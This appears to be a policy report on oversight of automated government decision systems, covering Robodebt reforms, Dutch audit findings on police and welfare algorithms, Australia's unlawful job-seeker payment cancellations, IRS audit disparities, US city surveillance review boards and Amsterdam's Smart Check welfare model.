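| Duty to assist the Ombudsman, and remote access to agency records | In force since 15 February 2025 |
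| Disclosure of automated decisions in privacy policies | Enacted, starts on 10 December 2026 |
| Government framework for automated decisions | Announced in July 2026, still to be developed |
| Private member's bill with a public register and Ombudsman audits | Introduced on 7 September 2026, not law |

The new cabinet rules address the stage at which the 2015 warning was lost. Proposals must now state whether the policy needs a change in the law, what legal advice departments have obtained, and whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, has reviewed and agreed with it. The Royal Commission had also wanted departments to attach the advice. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) explains that the government preferred short summaries, which it considered more helpful to ministers. But a summary leaves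 the wording to the department that wants the money, which is how cabinet came to be misinformed in 2015. Ministers are unlikely to read long legal opinions, but departments could easily have attached the advice behind a one-page summary.

The rules on draft advice are also weaker than the recommendation. The Royal Commission recommended a three-month limit, after which officials would have to finalise the advice or record why they had not. In May 2023 the Attorney-General's Department told the heads of government legal teams that officials could not disregard advice just because it was a draft, or leave it unfinished because it was inconvenient. Guidance at Social Services asks for outside advice to be finalised as soon as practicable, but sets no fixed deadline.

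The Ombudsman's position has improved most. The Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (2025) requires agency heads to ensure that their agencies use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and it places the same duty on every official personally. After giving written notice, the Ombudsman's staff may search an agency's electronic records from their own offices. In 2017 they could have used this power to look for the instructions behind the 2014 advice. An agency head who does not provide reasonable help with such a search commits an offence, unless the search would create an unacceptable security risk. The maximum fine is 10 penalty units, a few thousand Australian dollars. The act sets no separate penalty for breaching the general duty to assist.

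The government has also promised that people or divisions under investigation will not lead an agency's response to the Ombudsman. None of these changes requires the Ombudsman to ask whether a scheme is lawful, which it did not do in 2017. The act does not give the Ombudsman power to order a scheme to stop, and it sets no deadline for responding to the Ombudsman's findings. The anti-corruption commission nevertheless considered the reforms to cabinet procedure and to dealings with the Ombudsman sufficient to prevent a repeat of the conduct it had found, and made no recommendations.

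Progress on the rules for automated decisions has been much slower. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework, with plain-language explanations, routes to review and published algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted both recommendations in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports that in July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission reported, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead the development of a framework. The announcement does not bind any agency, because the rules have yet to be developed.

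The privacy duty is narrower but will apply sooner. It became law in December 2024 with a two-year delay, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes it as a requirement to include key details of automated decisions in privacy policies. This should improve on current practice. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that at least 23 federal agencies use automated decisions and only four disclose this explicitly on their websites. But a Robodebt recipient would have learned from a privacy policy only that software was involved, not that the department's own lawyers doubted the method.

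Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill in September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), federal agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant decisions, explain the results to the people affected, and let officials override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman review and audit systems. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Chaney cites the aged-care assessment tool whose results assessors could not change, and complains that the government's remedy covers only results that are "clearly incorrect".

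The bill's chances look poor without government support. OPAX lists five other bills by Chaney; four have been removed from the parliamentary agenda and one is pending. A year earlier, another independent member, Andrew Wilkie, had proposed changes to the oversight of automated welfare decisions in a bill described in his *Robodebt must never happen again* (2025). Meanwhile, automation continues without the framework. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government confirmed it would resume some suspended penalties in its automated compliance system for job seekers.

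Chaney's bill would probably have made Robodebt harder to start, because a written risk assessment would have had to describe averaging, which the cabinet proposal avoided. The audits are less certain to help, because they would fall to the office that let the scheme resume in 2017. That office can now search records for itself, but it would need lawyers and technical staff to judge what it finds. If an audit had also had to cover whether the law permitted the method, and had gone to the minister and parliament on the same day, Social Services would have had much less room for the explanations it gave in 2017.

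## Auditors, ombudsmen and parliamentary committees: following up until the system changes

Most auditors and ombudsmen cannot order a ministry to change a system, but they can return later and report publicly that nothing has changed. A ministry with a duty to respond must answer their recommendations, but it can accept one without taking any immediate action, and the system may then run unchanged for years.

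### Holding a minister to a promise

*Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), the audit of the justice ministry for 2025 by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), sets out the test the court applies when a minister promises to fix a weakness in how a ministry works. The minister needs a plan based on an analysis of the causes, with measures that would solve the problem, a realistic schedule with milestones, and an estimate of the staff and money required. The ministry's leadership must name one person with final responsibility. Managers must receive regular progress reports, and the minister must report progress accurately to parliament. The auditors consider the weakness resolved only when the measures work.

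Nobody can show that a ministry is late if there are no milestones. Each department can also wait for another to act when no named person is responsible, as happened in HMRC's child benefit exercise, where no single senior official was in charge.

The auditors rate every open weakness each year and note whether the minister has made progress. They can raise a weakness to "serious", as they did in May 2026 with the justice minister's coordination of the criminal justice system, where cases take too long. They had published 39 reports on problems in that system since 2012. The minister had not met all the conditions that parliament attached to its approval of the ministry's 2024 accounts. The auditors considered a formal objection under the public accounts law but did not make one, because parliament had already asked for a comprehensive plan. They warned that they would reconsider if the plan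 fell short.

The same ministry made faster progress on another weakness. In 2025 the auditors reported that some final criminal judgments were under a different name from the one the judge had intended. Within a year the ministry had written rules for correcting such cases, and the auditors lowered their rating from serious to ordinary. But an automated part of the problem remained. When someone's name changes in the population register, the criminal justice database adopts the new name immediately. Staff check the change only afterwards, by which time prosecutors, courts and the immigration service can already see a name that may be wrong. The agency running the database had decided to continue this practice without analysing the consequences for citizens.

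The minister replied that the state secretary would allow the automatic changes for a limited period under monitoring rather than stop them abruptly. The ministry knows of 867 wrongly named cases, which the auditors call a minimum. The repeat audit was useful because it distinguished the rules the ministry had written from the process that was still running, whereas an official who checked only for the new rules would have closed the file.

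### When a plan counts as implementation

Auditors often summarise their influence in one figure, the share of their recommendations that governments implement. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025* (2026), its yearly activity report, gives 73% for 2023. The figures for the three preceding years were 82%, 76% and 65%. These rates cover recommendations from the Rekenkamer's studies of policy and performance, and count a recommendation as followed if the ministry has completed, started or planned an action.

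The auditors gave one example of a followed recommendation in which they had asked the economics minister to explain the goals of a retraining scheme and how she would achieve them. She thanked them, promised to take the advice to heart, and wrote that she would try to make the goals clearer. An example of a recommendation not followed was to extend the national inspectorate's mandate. The minister responsible for flood protection replied that this would be inappropriate because other authorities supervised the relevant work. His or her refusal is more useful to parliament than the economics minister's promise, because it gives reasons that parliament can dispute.

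The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a stricter definition. It marks a recommendation as implemented when the agency has taken action that satisfies the recommendation's intent, and publishes the status of each one on its website. Its main measure is the share of recommendations made four years earlier that have been implemented, which gives agencies time to finish. That share has usually been between 70% and 80%. US law also gives agencies 180 days to tell congressional committees what they have done or plan to do about a GAO report.

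The similar percentages therefore measure different things. Suppose that out of 100 recommendations, ministries have completed 30, are working on 25, have plans for 18 and have done nothing about the other 27. The Dutch method gives a rate of 73%, while a count of completed actions gives 30%. The real Dutch split could be much better, but readers can't tell from the published rate.

Neither method is designed to measure correction time. Four years is a reasonable period for reforming a procurement system, but an agency that took four years to fix a system making 500 wrong decisions a month, as in the first section's example, would make 24,000 more of them and still count as a success. Both rates also give a recommendation to stop such a system the same weight as one to update a manual. An auditor could keep a separate list of faults in live systems, showing the days between each finding and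 a successful test of the corrected software. The list would probably be short enough for a committee to review at a hearing.

### Nine algorithms and a common standard

When the Netherlands Court of Audit first looked at government algorithms, there was no common standard to check them against. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) recommended clear definitions, concrete quality requirements, documented agreements and continuous monitoring. The Court then worked with government organisations to develop its own framework, which covers management and accountability, data and models, privacy, and basic IT controls, such as limits on who can change the software.

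The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms against this framework and published the results on 18 May 2022 in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. It looked for algorithms in current use with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of careless use, and for a mixture of policy areas and of simple and complex techniques. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

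| Organisation | What the algorithm helps with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Medical fitness to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matching traffic fines to vehicle owners | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checking benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasting where and when incidents are likely | Several failures, including no check for bias |
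| Migration directorate | Checking whether foreign nationals are already registered | Several failures, including unclear responsibilities after outsourcing |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judging passport photographs | Several failures, including no way to verify the results independently |
| Enterprise agency | COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
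| Social Insurance Bank | State pensions | Weak IT controls |

A failure in this table means that controls on the algorithm were inadequate, which does not prove that it made wrong decisions. A pass does not guarantee correct results in every case either. Six organisations, for example, did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone could have altered a pension calculation without the agency noticing, but the auditors did not report that anyone had.

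According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the state secretary for digitisation took immediate action and wanted to inform parliament of further measures before the summer recess. But the auditors found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed at odds with her intentions. She coordinated digital policy but did not run those two organisations, so the auditors called on the minister responsible for them to intervene. A recommendation can therefore have the support of one member of the government and still not be acted on by the people who operate the system.

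The recommendations on outsourcing, IT controls and checks for bias were in line with those made 16 months earlier, in January 2021. The auditors also warned against switching algorithms off too readily. The Social Insurance Bank had withdrawn an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left officials with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a broader survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), covering 70 organisations that were using, or had used, 433 AI systems. By their own account, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and only 5% of the systems were in the public Algorithm Register. Organisations also had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The Court's "focus" studies are short and report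 facts without making recommendations, so this one gave parliament a useful baseline but nothing for a minister to accept or the auditors to follow up.

### The police algorithm iTrechter

In 2026 the auditors returned to the police and examined a different algorithm, iTrechter (roughly "i-funnel"). It compares number-plate data from cameras along Dutch motorways with profiles of behaviour that police associate with particular crimes. A match produces a "hit". Officers in a mobile intervention team use their experience to decide which hits to pursue, and they need other signs of suspicious behaviour before they can use police powers.

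The Algemene Rekenkamer checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A public prosecutor approves each profile in advance, no profile may run for longer than a year, and officers discuss problems with the profiles' builders, who correct them quickly. But the police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, a legally defined study of privacy risks and how to reduce them. The software was also so outdated that, in the worst case, it could fail beyond repair. The police had intended for five years to replace it.

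The police also did not record what happened after hits on the profiles this team used, so nobody could establish how many hits officers had followed up or how many of those had led to a result. The police consider such tools very valuable, but without these figures neither they nor the auditors can calculate how often iTrechter flags an innocent driver.

The justice minister replied to the draft report on 29 April 2026. His main letter dealt with national security, criminal justice and the wrongly named convictions, and he left algorithms to an annex. Parliament's digital affairs committee then sent written questions on 27 May and had answers within two weeks, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). They were much more specific:

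- Nobody had ever checked iTrechter for discriminatory bias.
- The minister considered a data protection assessment unnecessary because the duty to do one took effect in May 2018, when iTrechter was already in use.
- The police would address the remaining medium and high risks while developing a successor, the Generic Sensing Platform.
- Asked for a timeline for reducing the privacy risks, the minister referred to the new platform and gave no date.

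The auditors answered questions from the same committee in a separate *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), where they distinguished direct from indirect discrimination. The police justified the characteristics in each profile with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule affects one group more than others. For example, a profile based on vans that make frequent night trips to a border town could single out traders of one nationality without mentioning nationality.

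The minister and the auditors disagree about whether the law requires a data protection assessment for iTrechter. The auditors' report treats the assessment as compulsory because iTrechter processes personal data on a large scale. The minister's argument has some logic, since the law requires the assessment before processing begins. But it would exempt the oldest systems, whose designers never had to consider the risks that an assessment covers. It also fits iTrechter poorly, because the system's profiles expire within a year and police keep introducing new ones.

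The police could introduce a bias check without a new platform by requiring one whenever they approve or renew a profile. Because of the one-year limit, every profile would be checked within 12 months. They could start recording the outcome of hits even sooner. They have already agreed to one change of this kind. The form on which officers request a profile will require them to explain why the intended use of the data is permitted. It can make sense to save other improvements for a new platform, since rewriting 15-year-old software just before retiring it may waste money and cause new faults.

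The minister's answers lack the milestones and named person responsible that the auditors' test requires. But the auditors did not include iTrechter among the ministry's formal weaknesses, so their yearly ratings do not cover it. Unless the auditors choose to return to it, the committee will have to keep asking about the date.

### Policy evaluations that leave out the cost

Governments also learn from evaluations, in which a ministry examines whether a policy achieved its aims and at what cost. Dutch ministries combine these in periodic reports on whole areas of policy. In a 2026 study, the Court of Audit found that only 22% of the reports it examined made clear, for a substantial part of the policy, whether the government had achieved its results at the lowest possible cost. In an October reply to a member of parliament, the finance minister endorsed the auditors' conclusions about the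 quality and use of these reports (Heinen, 2026, *Antwoorden op vragen van het lid Keijzer over uitgaven*).

A minister who reads one of the other 78% of reports cannot tell whether another method would have achieved as much for less money, although the policy it describes may well be sensible. An automated system is hard to judge for the same reason. Its supporters can point to the fraud it found, and its critics to the people it wrongly accused, without anyone having compared it with random checks or experienced staff.

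An evaluation also depends on data that someone must start collecting years in advance. If the police never record what hits lead to, an evaluator cannot reconstruct it later. Even a good evaluation usually covers several years of a policy, so a six-month software fault may not show up in the average. Evaluations are therefore better for deciding whether to keep a system than for discovering that it has gone wrong.

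### One changed word in Australia's job-seeker rules

Australians on unemployment benefits have to attend appointments, apply for jobs and meet other "mutual obligations". Since 2018 a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has recorded failures to meet them. Someone who collects five demerit points enters a "penalty zone" if officials consider them capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the payment stops, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that ran Robodebt, cancels the payments.

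Until April 2022, the law stated that an official "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet the obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a third failure without an excuse.

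The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people, most of whom were probably already below the poverty line, since the ordinary payment is too low to reach it. No official had considered these people's circumstances, though some might have lost their payment even if one had.

Services Australia had come close to preventing the fault in April 2021, when the bill was still a draft. It asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". DEWR answered that the bill was meant to support existing practice, not to change it, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Within DEWR, policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Later quality checks missed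 the problem because both agencies assumed that the automated cancellations were lawful. DEWR's software tests checked the system against its business rules, and software can pass such tests even when the rules no longer match the law.

| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 to September 2023 | The fault goes unnoticed until outside lawyers spot it while advising on another matter | About 17 months |
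| September 2023 to March 2024 | DEWR takes almost six weeks to request formal advice, then waits for a draft | About 6 months |
| March to 4 July 2024 | DEWR has the draft advice but continues the cancellations, then pauses them | About 4 months |
| July to late November 2024 | DEWR has paused the cancellations but not yet told the Ombudsman | Almost 5 months |

The department therefore knew of a possible fault for almost ten months before it stopped cancelling payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it unclear whether DEWR should have paused cancellations at the first warning, but thought the draft advice of March 2024 was enough to act on. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR had passed the risk to job seekers. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, about 350 of the 964 people lost their payments after the first warning, and about 130 after the draft advice. A temporary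 pause in September 2023 would have let some people keep payments they might lawfully have lost, but that is a small harm compared with cancelling hundreds of payments unlawfully.

The pause also did not cover cancellations under a different section of the law, which the system used to automatically cancel another 45 people's payments. DEWR did not pause those cancellations until 24 September 2024.

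The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened his investigation on 4 February 2025 and widened it in June (*Ombudsman update on investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). Officials had misled his office over Robodebt in 2017, but this time the department told it about the problem. By the time he reported in August, the main cancellations had been on hold for 13 months. His findings came too late to speed up the correction, but they could influence whether and how the cancellations resumed.

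DEWR accepted all seven recommendations on the day of publication (*Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). Some are much easier for an outsider to check than others. One is that DEWR should not resume the cancellations until its secretary, the department's most senior official, is satisfied that the errors are fixed and the process complies with the law. This needs no deadline, because people keep their payments during any delay. Its weakness is that the secretary judges whether the condition is met. Another is that both agencies should fix harmful automation errors "proactively and quickly", terms that give an auditor nothing to measure.

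A missing deadline had already delayed protections for people using digital employment services. The 2022 law required the secretary to set up a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, human rights, privacy and freedom from bias, but Parliament set no date. DEWR drafted the rules, then postponed them so that they would match the government-wide framework for automated decisions, which was still undeveloped when the government announced it again in July 2026. More than three years after the law passed, the protections did not exist. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have introduced them and revised them later. That would have been better, because the penalties they were meant to accompany had been in force the whole time.

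The consulting firm Deloitte completed a separate review of the software in June 2025. It could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound, and found that its logic did not match the policy or the law. According to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*, advocates called for an end to the scheme. In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, on correcting the cancellations and supervising the private firms that make many of the decisions about job seekers. The government confirmed in October 2026 that it would resume some of the suspended penalties. Publishing the test results and the secretary's reasons for considering the system lawful would let others check that judgement before anyone loses a payment.

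The Australian National Audit Office may provide a further check. Its *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making* describes an audit of automation in Services Australia's benefits programme, Centrelink. The auditors propose to examine oversight and risk management, the implementation of selected projects, and transparency and quality assurance. None of these criteria expressly covers whether the software matches the current law. An audit of quality assurance could include that question, but the agencies did plenty of quality assurance in 2022, all of it on the assumption that the software matched the law.

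### A tax agency's reply within months

A legislative committee can also press an agency on a finding from outside government. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to help choose which tax returns to audit. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, 2023) estimated it from names and places of residence. The paper found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers.

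The researchers then tested other ways of choosing returns. Selecting those with the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. The gap grew when they chose returns to avoid audits that found no error, or focused on wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. The disparity therefore depended partly on what the IRS set its software to find, which the agency could change without collecting data on race.

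The study appeared at the end of January 2023, while the Senate was considering Daniel Werfel's nomination as head of the IRS. In May, Werfel wrote to Ron Wyden, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, that the agency's initial research supported the finding. In September he announced that the IRS would change how it selected Earned Income Tax Credit claims for audit and substantially cut postal audits of several credits. Eight months from an outside study to an announced change is quick. The timing of the nomination probably helped, because senators could question Werfel before voting on him.

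To find out whether the announced change reduces the disparity, the IRS would have to repeat the researchers' calculation on returns selected under the new rules. If it halves its audits of these credits, fewer people will face a wrongful audit, but Black taxpayers may remain just as overrepresented among those it selects. Audit rates of 3% for one group and 1% for another, for example, would fall to 1.5% and 0.5%, leaving the ratio at three to one. In January 2025 Werfel left the agency and Wyden lost the committee chair, so the two people who had exchanged the letters no longer held the posts that let them make sure the promise was kept.

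## Review boards and city councils

A review board is a standing body that examines systems before or during their use and advises on, approves or rejects them. It can keep asking about a system after people such as Werfel and Wyden have moved on, as long as agencies give it the facts and someone has to act on its advice.

### How boards differ

An agency that picks the members of its own board can choose people who will not challenge it. If several politicians each have a say in choosing members, none controls the board alone. A board that can reject systems can stop a bad one, but its members then decide questions of policing or welfare policy, and voters cannot remove them. Many US cities avoid this problem by having the board advise and the elected council vote. A board that reviews a system only once will miss later changes, such as HMRC's decision to move its payroll check between the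 pilot and the rollout.

| Board | Who chooses the members | Power | Review after launch | Must elected members vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission | Mayor and council | Advises | Yearly reports | Yes |
| San Diego Privacy Advisory Board | Mayor and council | Advises | Yearly reports | Yes |
| Seattle Community Surveillance Working Group | Mayor and council | Advises | Yearly reviews by other offices | Yes |
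| West Midlands data ethics committee | Police and the elected police commissioner | Advises | When projects return to it | No |
| New York City task force, 2018–19 | Mayor | Recommended general policy | None | No |

In Seattle, an inspector general reviews how the police use approved technologies, and the city auditor does the same for other departments. The working group therefore doesn't have to rely on each department's own account of how it uses them.

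West Midlands Police in England builds its own predictive models, and since 2019 a committee of outside experts has reviewed the proposals and published its advice. In 2020 the committee advised the police not to continue with the existing form of a model meant to predict who would commit serious gun or knife violence. The developers had found a coding error that made the model look far more accurate than it was. Police had not yet used it on real people, so they had no past decisions to correct. The chief constable can reject the committee's advice, but must do so publicly.

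New York City's task force had much less information. A January 2018 law required it to recommend how the city should handle automated decision systems, but let agencies withhold information. Members asked the city for a list of its systems, or at least some examples to study, but received neither. The task force's November 2019 report contained general recommendations and did not assess any particular system.

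A legal right to documents helps only if the board can enforce it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes a lawsuit in Oakland alleging that the police and the city attorney's office broke the city's surveillance law by not providing documents the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to follow up on requests to departments.

### Councils that have to approve

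Oakland's commission spent 18 months drafting that law, and the council adopted it in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council* (2018). Before approving a technology, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and determine that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be safeguarded. Twenty-five US jurisdictions had similar laws by 2021.

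Under San Diego's TRUST Ordinance, a department must hold public meetings, then send the city's Privacy Advisory Board an impact report and a policy for using the technology, according to the board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026). If the board does not act within 90 days, the department can go straight to the city council. The council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the technology will safeguard civil rights, and that no effective alternative has lower costs and less impact on those rights. After approval, the department reports every year, and the council decides whether the department may keep using the technology.

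These surveillance laws cover only some automated decision systems. They apply to cameras and licence-plate readers, which photograph passing cars and let police search where a vehicle has been, but usually not to a benefits formula. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) found that most US technology legislation failed to manage automated decision systems, including predictive policing. Oakland has since banned predictive policing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) proposes using the surveillance laws as a model for all government algorithms, with the public or an accountable body approving each one before an agency adopts it.

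### Three warnings about San Diego's plate readers

San Diego's law grew out of an earlier mistake. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, mainly to gather traffic and parking data. Police began using the footage in 2018, and after public protests the whole camera system went dark in 2020, according to a newspaper report reposted as PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). (PANA is a local group that campaigned against the cameras.)

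In 2023 the San Diego police proposed new streetlight cameras with plate readers from Flock Safety. The city's Privacy Advisory Board recommended rejecting them on 22 June (OB Rag, *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights*, 2023). *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, a draft of the board's advice, said the main reason was that the police had not supplied critical information the law required. On 1 August the city council approved the plate readers by six votes to three (KGTV, *San Diego City Council approves use of 'smart streetlights'*).

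San Diego installed license plate readers in 2024, and a configuration error briefly let other Californian police agencies search its data. On 5 November 2025 the city's Privacy Advisory Board advised it to stop using the system. A week later a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice, and in December the full council voted five to three to keep the plate readers, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). In April 2026 the board rejected their continued use until the police had fully addressed its recommendations, according to its *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026).

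A San Diego council committee voted in October to drop Flock's plate readers. On 12 November, local media reported that police had allegedly used the system to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The council president moved the yearly review up from December. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a broadcaster's report, reports that a council member who had long supported the plate readers withdrew his support and that the mayor promised not to use his veto. On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end use of the plate readers. By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access.

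The vote came almost 41 months after the board's first warning, a year after its second, and four days after the news of the alleged misuse. Nearly all of the delay was therefore time the council took to decide. The council had reasons to wait. Police credited the plate readers with more than 420 arrests and the recovery of 440 stolen vehicles, and nobody could have known in 2023 what officers would do with the readers in 2026. The police also said they had expanded audits and tightened data-sharing rules after working with the board, according to Times of San Diego (2025).

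The yearly review gave the council an occasion to reverse its decision, but it may not have been necessary. A council can cancel a contract even where no law requires a yearly review, and KPBS counted 20 places across the country that voted in 2025 to reject, disable or end their use of Flock.

### How often councils refuse

City councils rarely reject surveillance technology outright. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022) found that, under seven local laws, councils had permanently rejected one proposal by January 2022 and had never ordered a department to stop using existing equipment. They had sent several proposals back for more analysis or a revised policy. American Community Media reported that Aaron Peskin, who wrote San Francisco's law, said the city had approved over 100 technologies and rejected none.

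A low refusal rate can mean that a council approves everything, or that departments fix or abandon their weakest proposals before the vote. Telling these apart requires a record of what each department first proposed and what the council finally approved. Oakland provides one such comparison. In October 2025 its commission voted 4–2 against a police plan for 290 plate readers, 40 movable cameras and a database that could also take in private security footage. A council committee then split 2–2, which would normally have sent the plan back for changes. Another committee put it on the full council's agenda anyway, and the council approved it 7–1 after the opposition had won some changes. Piedmont Exedra reports that members added stricter limits on data sharing and five independent audits over the two-year contract.

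Approval can be slow. By January 2024, more than a year after San Diego's law passed, only the police camera and plate-reader network had completed the whole process, which took eight months (GovTech's *San Diego Signs Sweeping Changes to Surveillance Law*). City staff had counted more than 300 technologies awaiting review. The council later moved faster, voting on 54 police policies in one evening. The session lasted nearly six hours, an average of less than seven minutes per policy, and most of the debate was about the plate readers. The council approved 52 of the policies unanimously. In July 2026, two months before the deadline for existing technologies, 24 in other departments were still waiting, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026).

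### How councils weakened the rules

San Diego's council responded to the backlog by giving departments more time and narrowing the law. In 2023 it moved the deadline for existing technologies from September 2023 to September 2026, StateScoop reported. In January 2024 it exempted fixed security cameras at city facilities and a database shared by more than 80 law enforcement agencies. It also gave the city until 2026 to produce a full list of its surveillance technologies. The mayor's office wanted to cut the board's review time from 90 days to 60, but the council dropped that change after board members testified that it would be unworkable (KPBS, 2024).

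Some of these exemptions may be sensible, since a volunteer board doesn't have time to study every camera in a city garage. Postponing the list did more harm, because it left the board in much the same position as New York's task force. In April 2026, members raised press reports about another Flock product, Nova. The city attorney told them that the agreement was only a trial and that Nova was not a surveillance technology for the board to review. In July, the board asked the attorney to explain how the city decides what counts. Exempting trials from review is a poor choice, because a city loses least if it discovers during a trial that a system does not work.

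Two members of Oakland's commission resigned in 2025, citing what they saw as the city's growing emphasis on mass surveillance, according to Local News Matters. Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that in July 2026 San Francisco's governing board was due to consider a large bill with a provision that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology.

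Residents can sometimes go to court. Lawfare compared 14 local surveillance laws and found that eight gave citizens a limited right to sue.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model unusually thoroughly before and during a pilot, and the city's own figures show the results. Work on the model, called Smart Check, began in 2019. Until then, caseworkers had read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. In more than half of these investigations, the city found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators, and be right more often. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

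The model used 15 facts about an applicant, including their assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates each fact's contribution separately and adds them up, so that staff can see what raised a score. Anyone scoring above 0.56 went to investigators. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, from which it could also learn any prejudice in the caseworkers' choices.

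The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the model and persuaded the city to run further tests on its confidential data. The results for the first version depended heavily on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
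|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth. The results can differ in this way because, in these data, about 60% of applications from non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of those from Dutch applicants. When the underlying rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure will widen it on another. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

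By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag someone without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then applied the same test to its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

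### A correction that did not last

The city tried to fix the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. On the test data, this nearly closed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and made the model less fair to full-time parents, who had already fared worse than other applicants.

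From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

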